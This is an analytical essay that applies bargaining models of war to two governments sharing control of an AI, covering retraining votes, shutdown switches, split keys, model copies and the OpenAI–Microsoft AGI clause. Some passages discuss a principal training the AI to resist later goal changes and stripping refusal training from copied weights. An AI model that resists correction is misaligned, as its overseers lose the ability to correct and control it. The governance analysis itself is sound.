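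The result bears on diplomats' long-held belief that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics such as Geoffrey Blainey replied that a weak state will concede to a strong one and that miscalculation is more likely between equals. Fearon thinks this reply is sound for ordinary disputes but fails when the concession is a source of power, because the weaker side then has a reason to fight before it gives anything up. For a shared AI, the riskiest distribution of power may therefore be one in which A is clearly ahead but B still has enough leverage to make a breakdown worthwhile.

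### Drawing lots for something nobody can divide

Fearon allowed that an indivisible issue could in principle leave no settlement both sides prefer to war. Powell argues that such a settlement always exists, even if the issue is indivisible, because war is a lottery. Suppose A and B are contesting a single master key to the AI, A would win it in a breakdown with probability 0.6, and a breakdown would destroy a fifth of the system's value. From a breakdown, A can expect 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 of the original value and B can expect 0.32. Both would do better by drawing lots with the same odds, since A could then expect 0.6 and B 0.4.

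The argument doesn't depend on how they fight. Any costly contest between parties who agree on the odds gives each of them the key with some probability and loses some value along the way. A random draw with the same probabilities avoids the loss, so it is better for both. Powell extends this to risk-seeking parties. If the two governments in the earlier example valued a share x of the AI at x², no division would satisfy them both. But a random draw that gives A the whole system with probability 0.6, and B otherwise, is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, compared with 0.5 and 0.3 from a breakdown.

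The parties lack a way to make the loser accept the result. Powell compares the situation to a contract dispute in which both firms would save money through arbitration, which works only if the loser can't go to court afterwards. Some scholars argue that sacred places and other charged territory come to seem indivisible. Powell accepts that people may bargain harder over such things, but says this can't by itself explain a war.

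Powell's point also suggests when a draw might work. Suppose B wins the master key, but A still employs many of the engineers and would have a 0.3 chance of taking it back. Using the earlier costs, a breakdown is worth 2 to A and accepting the result is worth nothing, so A breaks off. A accepts only if its chance is 0.1 or less. A draw is therefore most likely to hold when the prize immediately gives its winner overwhelming leverage, which is also when neither side would want to hand the prize over voluntarily. If the key leaves the loser with substantial leverage, the winner has to keep compensating the loser.

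### Powell's general condition

Powell (2006) traces these breakdowns to one inequality, which he had proved for a wide class of games in *The Inefficient Use of Power* (2004). The 2004 paper began from models of coups, civil wars, preventive wars and administrative procedure. In each model, two parties divide a stream of benefits but cannot commit to future divisions. Either party can use some form of power to secure a share for itself, but doing so destroys part of the stream. The amount each can secure changes over time.

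Let V be the present value of all the benefits A and B could divide, which is 1/(1 − δ), or 10 in the example. Let M_A(t) be the payoff A can guarantee itself from period t onwards whatever B does, and M_B(t) the same for B. In the games considered here, each side secures this amount by breaking off. Suppose A's guaranteed payoff is about to rise.

To keep B in the agreement, A has to offer it at least M_B(t). As in the data centre example, the most A can credibly offer is all of this period's benefits, worth 1, and from next period on whatever remains after A takes the M_A(t+1) it could get on its own. B therefore breaks off if

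M_B(t) > 1 + δ[V − M_A(t+1)]

Since 1 + δV equals V, subtracting M_A(t) from both sides and rearranging gives Powell's condition:

δM_A(t+1) − M_A(t) > V − [M_A(t) + M_B(t)]

The left side is how much A's leverage grows in one period. The right side is the surplus from avoiding a breakdown, which is the total value minus what the two sides could secure separately. If A's leverage grows by more than that surplus, a breakdown is certain.

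Powell gives two other ways to read the same inequality. In one, what B can secure now and what A can secure next period add up to more than there is to divide, so no agreement can satisfy both claims. In the other, B's present leverage is worth more than everything A can hand over today plus everything A can credibly promise for later. He also shows that the condition never holds when the parties face the same situation in every period, because nobody's leverage grows.

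The data centre example from earlier shows how demanding the condition is. A's chance was about to rise from 0.6 to 0.8, which would raise M_A from 5 to 7, and M_B is 3 today. The left side is 0.9 × 7 − 5 = 1.3 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so the condition fails. B still broke off, which is possible because Powell's condition is sufficient for a breakdown but not necessary. It identifies shifts so large that no bargaining procedure could prevent a breakdown. B broke off over a smaller shift because A would make all the later offers and keep the whole surplus. For the condition to hold, A's chance would have to rise above about 0.88.

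The same gap appears in the example that starts with an equal split and p = 0.65. If A makes the offers, B breaks off once a concession would raise A's chance above 0.678. Powell's condition guarantees a breakdown only if the concession would raise that chance above about 0.933. Between those values, the outcome depends on how the principals bargain.

### What counts as breaking off

Powell's other cases show that the use of power need not be violent. In a model by the political scientist Rui de Figueiredo, a party that is rarely in office happens to win power. It can make its policy hard for rivals to undo, for example by placing it under an agency whose procedures courts can review, but this makes the policy rigid and less useful. A party that expected to return to office often could rely on mutual restraint, but a weak party can't punish its rival later, so it locks the policy in anyway.

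A principal in temporary control of a shared AI could do something similar by training it to resist later changes to its goals, even if this made the AI worse at its work for everybody. This is an inference from Powell's cases, but it fits the structure of his argument. It suggests watching for times when a principal is unusually strong but doesn't expect to stay so, such as when its own staff are running the system during a move between data centres. In one of the civil war models Powell discusses, rebels fight for the same reason. The government is briefly weak, will probably recover, and can't promise to treat the rebels as well when it does.

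First-strike advantages also fit the inequality. Whenever A chooses to talk, B gets the chance to move first, so A's decision to keep bargaining in effect shifts leverage to B. Powell shows that no division can satisfy both sides if moving first rather than second raises A's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), where d is the fraction of the total value that a breakdown would destroy. The increase of 0.3 in the earlier surprise-seizure example is too large if d = 0.2 but not if d = 0.25.

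None of this depends on either side being mistaken about the other, and Powell thinks scholars have underrated how many real wars are like this. In most models based on private information, a state that knew exactly how much its rival wanted would always rather concede that much than fight. Powell argues that before the Second World War, Britain instead made concessions while Hitler's aims were unclear and became less willing to make them as his aims became clearer. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's demand for land in the east, "I don't see any way of accommodating him". Powell concedes that the evidence before the summer of 1940 also fits the view that Hitler was gambling on Britain backing down. He rests his case mainly on Germany's attack on Britain that summer, after Britain had made clear that it would not back down.

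If Powell is right, better monitoring of a shared AI would solve only part of the problem. Audits that let B see exactly what A can do with the system would prevent breakdowns caused by bluffing. But they could also show B that A is about to gain a decisive advantage, and B would then break off talks sooner.

### Who makes the offers

Fearon's result that a jump of any size can cause a breakdown troubled Powell, because rivers and mountain ranges are common and so small jumps must be too. The result depends partly on how Fearon represents costs. In his game each side bears a fixed cost once, while the value of the territory lasts for ever. As δ approaches 1, the total stake grows without limit and the cost becomes negligible beside it. A cost of 1 is a tenth of the stake when δ = 0.9 and a thousandth when δ = 0.999. Powell replaces the fixed cost with a fraction d of all present and future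 value, so the cost of a breakdown does not become negligible however patient the parties are.

This change alone makes little difference if the dissatisfied side also makes the offers. With d = 0.2, x = 0.5, p = 0.65 and δ = 0.9, B breaks off after a jump of about 0.031, and with δ = 0.99 a jump of about 0.003 is enough. B doesn't benefit from the value that peace preserves, because A takes all of it. If B concedes, it gives up the chance to break off at today's odds and gets something worth no more than a breakdown at tomorrow's odds.

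The threshold rises sharply if the conceding side makes the offers. Suppose that A is still dissatisfied but B now proposes each division, and both are very patient. In each period B has to give A only as much as A would get from a breakdown, which after the concession is p⁺(1 − d), and B keeps the rest. Breaking off gives B (1 − p)(1 − d) per period. B therefore breaks off only if

(1 − p)(1 − d) > 1 − p⁺(1 − d)

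which simplifies to p⁺ − p > d/(1 − d). If a breakdown destroys a fifth of the value, the jump must exceed 0.25. If it destroys a tenth, the jump must exceed 0.11, and if it destroys a hundredth, about 0.01. Once a breakdown destroys half the value or more, no jump is large enough, because a probability can't rise by more than 1.

In the retraining right example, the concession raises A's chance from 0.65 to 0.8, and d = 0.2. Breaking off is worth 0.35 × 0.8 = 0.28 per period to B. If A makes the offers, conceding leaves B with 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so B breaks off. If B makes the offers, it gives A 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and keeps 0.36, so it concedes. The same transfer can therefore lead to a breakdown or a settlement, depending on which government makes the offers. Powell explains that a side with more bargaining power gets more of the surplus, which cushions it against an adverse shift.

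This seems to suggest letting the principal that is making the concession write the terms, but B also needs to remain the proposer afterwards. If the right B hands over lets A change the AI first and leaves B to respond, B gives up its role as proposer along with the leverage. The smaller threshold then applies, because A will make the offers from the next period on.

Powell regards jumps as large as d/(1 − d) as less plausible than the small ones that Fearon's version requires, at least for territory. Some control rights over an AI, however, might move p by more than ceding any mountain pass would. The fraction d may also be small if both governments think the AI is worth vastly more than the buildings and staff they would lose in a breakdown. The prospect of losing most of the system's value would strongly protect against a breakdown, but for this to work the principals would have to leave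 the system vulnerable.

### Slow shifts that don't stop

Powell doubted that differences in economic growth usually change military power fast enough to satisfy his condition, although he cautioned that plausible numbers are very hard to find for models this simple. He found the clearest sudden shifts in legislatures, where a party that wins a majority gains large powers overnight and may lose them at the next election. These observations might seem reassuring for a shared AI in which A's advantage grows gradually.

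Colin Krainin, in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (2017), found that slow shifts can also cause war if they persist. The reason is visible if Powell's argument runs over several periods. Suppose A gives B all the benefits for n periods. After that, A can't credibly accept less than it could secure at its new odds. B's best possible payoff from waiting is therefore V − δⁿM_A(t+n), and B breaks off today if M_B(t) is larger. When a breakdown destroys a fraction d of the value, the condition becomes

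δⁿp(t+n) − p(t) > d/(1 − d)

where p(t) is A's chance in period t.

Suppose d = 0.1 and δ = 0.99, so that the stream is worth 100, and A's chance rises from 0.50 by two percentage points per period until it reaches 0.70 after ten periods. Powell's one-period condition for breakdown requires a discounted shift of more than 0.11, and A's is about 0.015. Over ten periods, however, the discounted shift is about 0.13, which is large enough. B gets 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45 by breaking off now and at most 43 by waiting, even if A hands over every benefit of the AI for those ten periods. The result depends on how long the shift is expected to last, since B could still gain from waiting if A's chance stopped rising at 0.60. It also depends on patience, since with δ = 0.9 the payoffs ten periods away count for too little to justify a breakdown today.

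This is consistent with the salami result, because in that game A's leverage grows only when B concedes something. In the slow-shift example, A's chance rises whatever they agree to, and A can't slow the rise to reassure B.

A joint project is likely to contain both kinds of growth. The principals can vote on who may retrain the AI, but A's engineers may also learn more about the system each month than B's do, and the principals don't vote on that. If B expects this difference to persist, it has the most reason to break off at the beginning, while its chance is still 0.5 and before A has gained anything an outsider would notice. A could remove much of that reason by training B's engineers alongside its own, but it would have to start before the gap opened.

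## Which parts of control over a shared AI change leverage, and by how much

In Fearon's and Powell's models, A and B divide one thing, and a single curve p(x) links A's share to its leverage. The principals of a shared AI have at least seven things to divide, and each probably has its own curve. No one seems to have measured any of these curves. The table shows how they might look, mostly inferred from the two models and from proposals for joint AI projects.

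| What the principals divide | Valued in itself? | How it feeds leverage | Size of the pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective weights | Yes | Indirectly, if the AI's work makes one side richer or better armed | Very small, if results follow the weights smoothly |
| Access to outputs | Yes | Slowly, through research and growth, or suddenly if an output is a weapon | Very small (hours of use), with rare large exceptions |
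| Votes on retraining | Hardly | A side that can win a vote alone can change the AI's goals | Votes are small, but leverage moves only at a majority or a veto |
| Shutdown power | No | Lowers what the other side can win by seizing the AI | One switch, though each side can hold one |
| A copy of the model | Partly | Lets its holder run the AI without the partner, from the first day | All or nothing, and nobody can take it back |
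| Computing hardware | Yes | Makes a copy usable and, in bulk, a rival AI possible | Single chips, but leverage rises steeply near the amount needed to go alone |
| Know-how | Partly | Lets its holder build the next version | Very small and continuous, without any vote |

### Objective weights and access to outputs

Objective weights seem to affect leverage least. If A's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.51, the AI does slightly more for A, and A is no better placed to seize the system. But A and B care about the work the AI does, which may not change smoothly with the weight.

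Suppose the AI splits a budget between A's projects and B's by maximising wU_A + (1 − w)U_B, where w is A's weight and U_A and U_B are the benefits to each side. If each side's benefit grows in proportion to its budget, the AI gives the whole budget to whichever side has the larger weight. A gets nothing at w = 0.49 and everything at w = 0.51, as abrupt a change as in a majority vote. If each benefit grows with the logarithm of the budget, so that every doubling is worth the same, A's share of the budget equals w. If it grows with the square root, a weight of 0.6 gives A about 69% of the budget.

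Weights are finely divisible only where extra resources bring diminishing returns, or where the principals define a weight as a share of the AI's budget or running time. Such a share is also easier to check. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure rivals about its AI, points out that developers' training methods sometimes fail to make a system follow its written specification. If so, nobody could reliably train an AI to use a weight of 0.51 instead of 0.50, or verify that it did.

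The weight the AI gives each side's goals can also change leverage. If one of A's goals is a stronger army, an AI that serves A more will raise A's chance of winning if bargaining breaks down. The principals could reduce this effect by forbidding the AI to help either side against the other. But Patell and Guest point out that an AI that does useful research will produce inventions with military uses, which A could exploit without any further help from the AI.

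Access to outputs also has the advantage of coming in small amounts, but the holder's leverage depends on who can withdraw that access. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that when countries buy their AI from abroad, the supplier can degrade the service or cut it off. If A runs the data centre, B could receive 60% of the AI's output and still be the weaker party.

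### Votes, shutdown power and copies

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most concrete plan for voting. Nine founding countries start a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. The United States gets 52% of the votes and the other eight founders share 15%. Other countries and companies can buy 23%, and the remaining 10% goes to countries that agree to stop training their own frontier models. Most decisions need a simple majority. Major ones, such as the AI's goals and the release of the model, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

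Under the simple majority rule, a member that goes from 49% to 51% of the votes gains full control of ordinary decisions, and any further votes up to 66% give it no more power. The US would have 52%, so the other members would have no power over ordinary decisions. Forethought intends this because it thinks the US would not join otherwise and because the two-thirds rule protects the other members on the most important decisions.

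However, that protection depends on the exact terms. The draft treaty at the end of the proposal leaves out the founders' separate consent and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. It also lets companies buy equity without votes. If companies bought all of the 23% and the count left out equity without votes, the US would hold 52 of 77 voting points, or 67.5%, and could change the AI's goals on its own. Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and probably doesn't intend this, but share sales alone could transfer control without a vote on the transfer.

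Forethought would also give the leaders of every founding country a switch that can shut down the project's data centres, to guard against the US taking them over. A switch reduces what A can win, though it gives B nothing to use. Take the earlier case in which A would prevail with probability 0.65 and prefers breaking off, which is worth 5.5 to it, to an even split, which is worth 5. If B's switch would still work with probability q after a seizure, breaking off is worth only 6.5(1 − q) − 1 to A. A 1 in 13 chance that the switch works is enough for A to accept the even split.

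B's threat to press the switch is credible if A has seized the AI, since B then gets nothing from it. The threat is much less credible as a way to demand a larger share while the agreement stands, because pressing the switch would also end B's own benefits.

A party with its own copy of the model can avoid both the vote and the switch. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI published the weights of some models, meaning the numbers that make up a trained system (not the objective weights discussed above). As a result, the US government can now run those models on isolated classified networks without negotiating a usage policy. Patell and Guest add that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. The same is presumably true of training that makes it serve two principals, so A could raise its own objective weight to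 1 on its private copy.

The size of the jump depends on what else A has. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a developer who releases weights but keeps the data and computing power has handed over an artifact without the capacity to produce it. A government needs both a copy of the weights and chips before it can do much without its partner. If having both would raise A's odds from 0.65 to 0.85, B could safely concede either one, and A's odds would jump only when B conceded the second.

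Giving everyone a copy doesn't remove the problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a US-led partnership that might transfer the trained weights to a licensed company or agency in each member state, and later sell or transfer the chips. Equal copies might leave p unchanged, but each member could then carry on alone, so it would lose less from a breakdown. If each side's loss fell from 0.1 of the total value to 0.02, the bargaining range around 0.65 would shrink from 0.55–0.75 to 0.63–0.67. The shutdown switches would also stop working as a deterrent.

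### Hardware and know-how

Chips are as divisible as land, but B's leverage probably changes little with the first chips it gains, rises steeply over some uncertain range, and then levels off. Abecassis and colleagues explain that the cost of using an AI grows with the number of users, while the cost of training one does not. A few thousand extra chips therefore let B serve more of its citizens without making B any more independent. B becomes independent when it can pay for a whole frontier training run, which they project will cost $6.6 billion in hardware and electricity by 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. They caution that these figures rest on weak methods and that the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral came fairly close to the frontier for less.

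Hardware is helpful because one side can use it while the other holds it. Patell and Guest suggest that the US could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the US broke its promises, the host could seize or destroy the chips, so B would have leverage while A benefited from the hardware. Forethought's plan includes a weaker version, with half of the computing power on US soil and half in other founding countries.

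Know-how is the hardest part of control to bargain over. Abecassis and colleagues observe that leading developers protect their methods mostly as trade secrets rather than patents. They argue that any partnership should provide for sharing the secrets its members develop together. But engineers also learn by doing the work, and a vote can't take that knowledge away, so know-how causes the kind of slow shift in bargaining power that Krainin studied.

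It is therefore only roughly true that objective weights shift leverage smoothly while control rights shift it in jumps. Votes and copies fit this rule. But objective weights can also shift leverage in jumps if the AI simply adds up benefits, and know-how gives real control over the AI's future but shifts leverage smoothly.

### Letting A retrain the AI alone

Suppose both governments must currently approve any retraining of the AI, and A asks for the power to retrain it alone. That power would raise A's chance of prevailing from 0.65 to 0.85. Both numbers are illustrative, and the discount factor and costs are the same as before.

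Breaking off today is worth 2.5 to B. If B agrees and keeps half of the benefits, it gets 0.5 this period and a breakdown option worth 0.5 next period, or 0.95 in total. Even if A gave B everything the AI produced this period, the total would be 1.45. B therefore breaks off if A makes the offers. The jump of 0.20 is about seven times the 0.028 that B would tolerate.

The outcome can change if B makes the offers and both sides are very patient, because Powell's threshold is then d/(1 − d), where d is the share of the AI's value that a breakdown would destroy. A jump of 0.20 exceeds this threshold whenever d is less than a sixth. If d is a fifth, B concedes and keeps 0.32 per period, against 0.28 from breaking off. If d is a tenth, B breaks off, because that gives it about 0.32 and conceding leaves it with about 0.24. Powell's general condition isn't met here, since A's chance would have to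 exceed about 0.93.

So the answer depends heavily on d, which nobody knows for an AI project. It need not be small, since a project only months ahead of its rivals could lose most of its value if a quarrel stopped work for a year. In that case, B could reasonably make this concession.

### Cutting a control right into smaller pieces

Fearon's peaceful result suggests transferring the retraining right in stages. If B keeps half of the benefits throughout, the first stage can raise A's chance to 0.678, and each later stage can be a little larger, so six yearly stages reach 0.85 without giving B a reason to break off. Monthly stages barely shorten the transfer. With a monthly discount factor of 0.99, it takes 59 stages, or nearly five years, which many people in the field would regard as a very long time. Staging also doesn't protect B after the transfer, since B's option to break off is worth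 just as little after six small steps as after one large one.

Each stage must also actually limit the shift in power. Letting A retrain alone with only a small amount of computing power would not limit it much, because a little further training can undo a lot. A waiting period seems better. A could retrain alone, but each change would take effect only after a wait of 90 days in the first stage, 60 in the second and 30 in the third. During the wait, B can still break off at the old odds, as in Fearon's model.

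Cryptographers can divide the right a key grants by splitting the key among nine people, so that any six can reconstruct it and any five learn nothing about it. Forethought proposes splitting the model's encrypted weights among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them without two-thirds of the founders.

With two principals, a third key holder can have a similar effect by dividing the chance of having the right to authorise retraining, though the right itself is still indivisible. Suppose A, B and a neutral party hold one key each and any two can authorise retraining. If B thinks the neutral party would side with A one time in ten, the arrangement raises A's expected chance by 0.02, which B can accept even when A makes the offers. If B thinks it would happen one time in four, the rise is 0.05 and B refuses.

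Split keys protect a stored model better than a running one, because running it means decrypting it on somebody's chips. Forethought qualifies its proposal with "if technically feasible". Attestation partly addresses this problem: a sealed part of a chip signs a statement about what the chip is running, so B can check A's machines remotely. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of ways to govern AI systems while they run, rates attestation as a minor tool for one country acting alone but a main one for a group of countries, which can set up a shared authority to certify the signatures.

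Nuclear weapons offer a precedent for shared keys. From the late 1950s until 1963, the Royal Air Force operated American Thor missiles from bases in England. British crews could launch them, but an American officer had to turn a second key to arm the warhead, so neither country could use the missiles alone. Patell and Guest cite a related device, the permissive action link, a lock that prevents anyone from firing a weapon without authorisation. They think it shows that credible locks are feasible, but note that it restrains individuals, not the armed forces that own it. Similarly, a lock that A puts on its own engineers would reassure B about those engineers but not about A itself.

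The Thor arrangement is also easier than the AI case in two respects. Nobody could copy a warhead over a network, and the British key restrained the US little because it covered only those missiles and the US had many other weapons. B's key to the shared AI would restrain A about as little if A had a second AI of its own.

Rotation, which Fearon lists among the ways to share something indivisible, works badly for the retraining right. Suppose A and B hold the right in alternate periods, and A's chance of prevailing is 0.85 in its own turn and 0.45 in B's. At the end of its turn, B can break off while it still holds the right, which is worth 4.5. If B hands the right over, it can get at most everything this period plus whatever A can't secure afterwards, which comes to 1 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 3.25. B therefore keeps the right and the agreement fails. Powell's general condition is met here, so no bargaining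 procedure can make this rotation work, and shorter turns don't help because the swing in leverage stays the same. With these costs, rotation can work only if the swing is below about 0.27. It could suit a role that shifts leverage less, such as chairing the committee that schedules the AI's work.

### Would advanced AI give a sudden, decisive advantage?

Some writers think control of the most advanced AI would raise p close to 1. This is usually called a *decisive strategic advantage*, which Patell and Guest define as the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and keep that position indefinitely. They list former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors (2025) among those who have claimed that sole possession of powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence and produce such an advantage.

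The sceptics' main argument is that a state can win decisively against a nuclear power only if it reduces the harm it expects from retaliation to a level it could bear, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold together. Patell and Guest report that the researcher who supplied their definition thinks this is unlikely.

Researchers also disagree about what rivals would do. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors, who think preventive conflict is likely, at one extreme and Burdette and co-authors (2025) at the other. Someone with doubts about the technology could hold either view, because a government may attack over an advantage that it wrongly believes is coming.

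For A and B, the beliefs needed to cause a breakdown depend on the bargaining procedure. Suppose B thinks there is some chance that the sole right to retrain would give A total control, and that otherwise it would leave A's odds at 0.65. Suppose also that B would learn which is true by the next period. If A makes the offers, B breaks off once it puts that chance above one in nine. A government that thought the whole idea rather unlikely could still walk out. If B makes the offers, both are very patient and a breakdown would destroy a fifth of the value, B breaks off only if the chance is above about 71%, which few sceptics would grant. (These figures apply the two models to a question neither was built for.)

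Patell and Guest draw a more hopeful conclusion from uncertainty. A rival that isn't sure an advantage is possible, or that its opponent would abuse one, needs less reassurance to refrain from attacking. It may also expect to catch up, so promises need to last only for a while. Most of this debate concerns states that build separate AIs. A partner in a joint project would see more of the work and might hold a shutdown switch, so one extra right probably changes leverage less than sole possession would.

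### A contract that tied rights to AGI

Under a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end abruptly once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license only its "pre-AGI" technology. The companies shared rights to the models more than control over the models' goals, and a court could enforce their agreement.

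Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI alone could decide when this had happened, so OpenAI, which stood to gain from the jump, could choose its date. It also reported that observers saw this power as possible leverage and that Microsoft was reportedly worried about a premature declaration.

The companies changed the clause in stages. According to press reports that Willison cites, a 2023 agreement counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. This replaced a judgement with a profit threshold, though someone still had to estimate whether the systems could reach it.

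In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). They also set different end dates for different rights. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if AGI came sooner. Its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 or when the panel verified AGI, whichever came first, and its exclusive rights would end at AGI. Microsoft also gained permission to pursue AGI without OpenAI. A declaration would still have ended some of Microsoft's rights, but no longer nearly all of them, and OpenAI could no longer trigger that loss alone.

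The trigger now seems to be gone. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to models and products through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention the panel. Willison reads it as the end of the clause, and The Decoder, a technology news site, also reports that the clause is gone. The licence still ends abruptly in 2032, but both firms know the date and neither can move it.

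OpenAI and Microsoft both have more outside options than before. OpenAI can sell through any cloud provider, and *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reported in June that Microsoft was building its own models. Microsoft's interest in OpenAI is now largely financial. *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (Infobae, 2026) reports that Microsoft held a 24% stake in September, down from about 27% a year earlier, and received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI that quarter.

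### Proposals for joint projects, and whether any exists

No group of governments appears to run a frontier AI together. Abecassis and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that multinational development of frontier AI had no direct precedent, and the agreements since then have had other purposes. In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, signed an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is meant to promote cooperation and governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, 22 leaders called for shared standards and verification, but the leaders of the US, China, Britain and France were not among them, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). In November, the US and nine partners signed a declaration on supply chains and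 working groups, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The closest thing to a political push for joint development comes from mid-sized countries. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has called for coalitions of like-minded countries to build AI as well as govern it. Abecassis and colleagues propose such a coalition, whose members would pool chips, researchers and data and receive access in proportion to their contributions. Their plan leaves open whether the project would run the models centrally, license them or publish them. That choice would greatly affect bargaining, because others could cut off a member's access to centrally run models, whereas publication would give every member a permanent copy.

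Forethought's plan is an interim arrangement. The members would negotiate a permanent one within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner. *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, a related note, favours a time limit because the first AGI project might turn into a world government, and the founders shouldn't settle its constitution too early. That worry is sensible, but a deadline also fixes when the members will bargain again, with whatever leverage they have by then. The US would have spent the interim making the ordinary decisions and hosting half of the computing power. If its partners expected this to leave them much weaker in the second negotiation, Fearon's argument would apply to the first negotiation.

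## Paying in benefits instead of control

If the partners in Forethought's plan expect the United States to be much stronger when the members negotiate again, they could ask it to limit that advantage instead of walking away. Chadefaux (2011) builds a general argument on this idea in *Bargaining over power*, asking why a side that is about to grow stronger wouldn't give up some of its future strength now, since a war would hurt both sides. Fearon had mentioned the possibility in 1995 without proving that it works.

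In this argument, parties bargain over *benefits*, which they want for their own sake, and *capabilities*, which they want only because these affect who would win a fight. In a shared AI, the work the system does for each government is mostly a benefit, while a shutdown switch or a vote on retraining is close to a pure capability. If governments A and B can trade benefits for capabilities, A can take its gains as work done for its goals and keep its leverage unchanged.

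### A shift that nobody can bargain over

Chadefaux starts with the familiar problem in a two-period version of Fearon's game, with A again making the offers. A's chance of prevailing is p₁ in the first period and p₂ in the second, and no agreement can change either.

As in the data centre example, the most A can credibly offer B is everything now and B's breakdown payoff afterwards, which here is 1 − p₂ − c_B. B therefore breaks off immediately if

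(1 + δ_B)(1 − p₁) − c_B > 1 + δ_B(1 − p₂ − c_B)

where δ_B is B's discount factor. Solving for p₂ gives

p₂ > [(1 + δ_B)p₁ + (1 − δ_B)c_B]/δ_B

*Negotiating Power* (Chadefaux 2009), the dissertation behind the article, gives an example in which A's chance of winning rises from one third to three quarters, with δ_B = 0.9 and c_B = 0.2. Breaking off is worth about 1.07 to B. Even if A gives B everything now, staying is worth only 1.045, so B breaks off. B would stay if A's chance rose to no more than about 0.726.

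A breakdown requires a much larger shift in the two-period game than in the endless games of earlier sections, where a rise from 0.6 to 0.8 was enough. With these numbers, no shift causes a breakdown if A's chance already exceeds about 0.46, because B has only one later period to lose. The short game therefore understates the danger, but it makes the remedy easier to see.

### Trading leverage for benefits

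In the second version of the game, an offer has two parts, (x, r). As before, x is A's share of this period's benefits. The new term, r, is A's share of the resources that determine each side's chance of prevailing if bargaining breaks down next period, so A's chance is then p(r). Chadefaux assumes that p is continuous and goes from 0, when A holds none of the resources, to 1, when A holds them all. He also assumes that r gives nobody a direct benefit and that x doesn't affect the chance of prevailing.

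Every subgame perfect equilibrium of this game is peaceful. Chadefaux proves this by finding an offer that both sides always prefer to a breakdown. In this offer, A leaves r unchanged and takes a share of the benefits equal to its current chance of prevailing, p. B then gets 1 − p now and, next period, at least what a breakdown at the same odds would give it. B prefers this to breaking off today because it postpones the cost. A gets p now and p + c_B next period, which is also better for A than a breakdown. Since A can always make this offer, it never gains by making one that B rejects.

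The proof doesn't depend on how much stronger A was expected to become, because the offer sets r directly and that growth never happens.

In the dissertation's example, suppose that A, like B, loses 0.2 in a breakdown and has a discount factor of 0.9. A's chance of winning in a breakdown might rise to three quarters because A gains the right to retrain the AI alone. If A gives up that right and its chance stays at one third, it can take about 0.35 of the benefits now and 0.53 next period. This deal is worth 0.83 to A, compared with 0.43 from a breakdown. B gets 1.07 from either the deal or a breakdown.

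A doesn't have to give up all its growth. The table, calculated from the same example, shows the most A can take for different levels of leverage next period.

| A's chance next period | A's share now | A's share next period | Value to A today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | B breaks off | none | 0.43 |

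A gets 0.09 more of the benefits today for each tenth of next period's leverage it gives up. A is indifferent among the first four rows because it discounts the future at the same rate as B. It loses only if it insists on the last row.

The same trade would settle the dispute from the section on jumps, in which A had a 0.65 chance of prevailing but only half of the benefits. That bargain failed because the only way to raise A's share was to give it the sole right to retrain the AI. If B could instead raise A's objective weight and keep its own veto over retraining, A's chance of prevailing would stay at 0.65, and A could demand at most 0.75 of the benefits. That would leave B with a stream worth 2.5, the same as it would get from a breakdown. A still couldn't promise to stop at 0.6, but it wouldn't need to, because B's unchanged bargaining power would keep A's share from rising above 0.75.

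Chadefaux says in his dissertation that the peaceful result holds for any bargaining procedure that leaves both sides free to fight. That seems too strong, because the proof covers only the case where A makes the offers, and Fearon found that simultaneous, incompatible demands can lead to war even when good settlements exist.

A peaceful trade can also end shared control. Suppose B's discount factor is 0.7 while A's is still 0.9. A's best offer gives B about 93% of the first period's benefits in return for enough control to raise A's chance from one third to 0.8. B accepts because the offer is worth as much to it as breaking off. In the second period B's threat is worth nothing, and A takes everything. Chadefaux doesn't discuss this case, but it follows from his model. A government with an election next year might voluntarily sell its say over the AI to one that can wait.

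### What A would have to hand over

In the model, r stays where the agreement puts it until the next period. Few concessions over an AI would stay in place automatically. If A promises not to use its right to retrain the system, it still has the right and can use it the next day. A has given something up only if it can't quickly take it back, for example if retraining now needs a key that B holds. Deleting a copy of the AI also counts if B can confirm there isn't another one, which would be hard.

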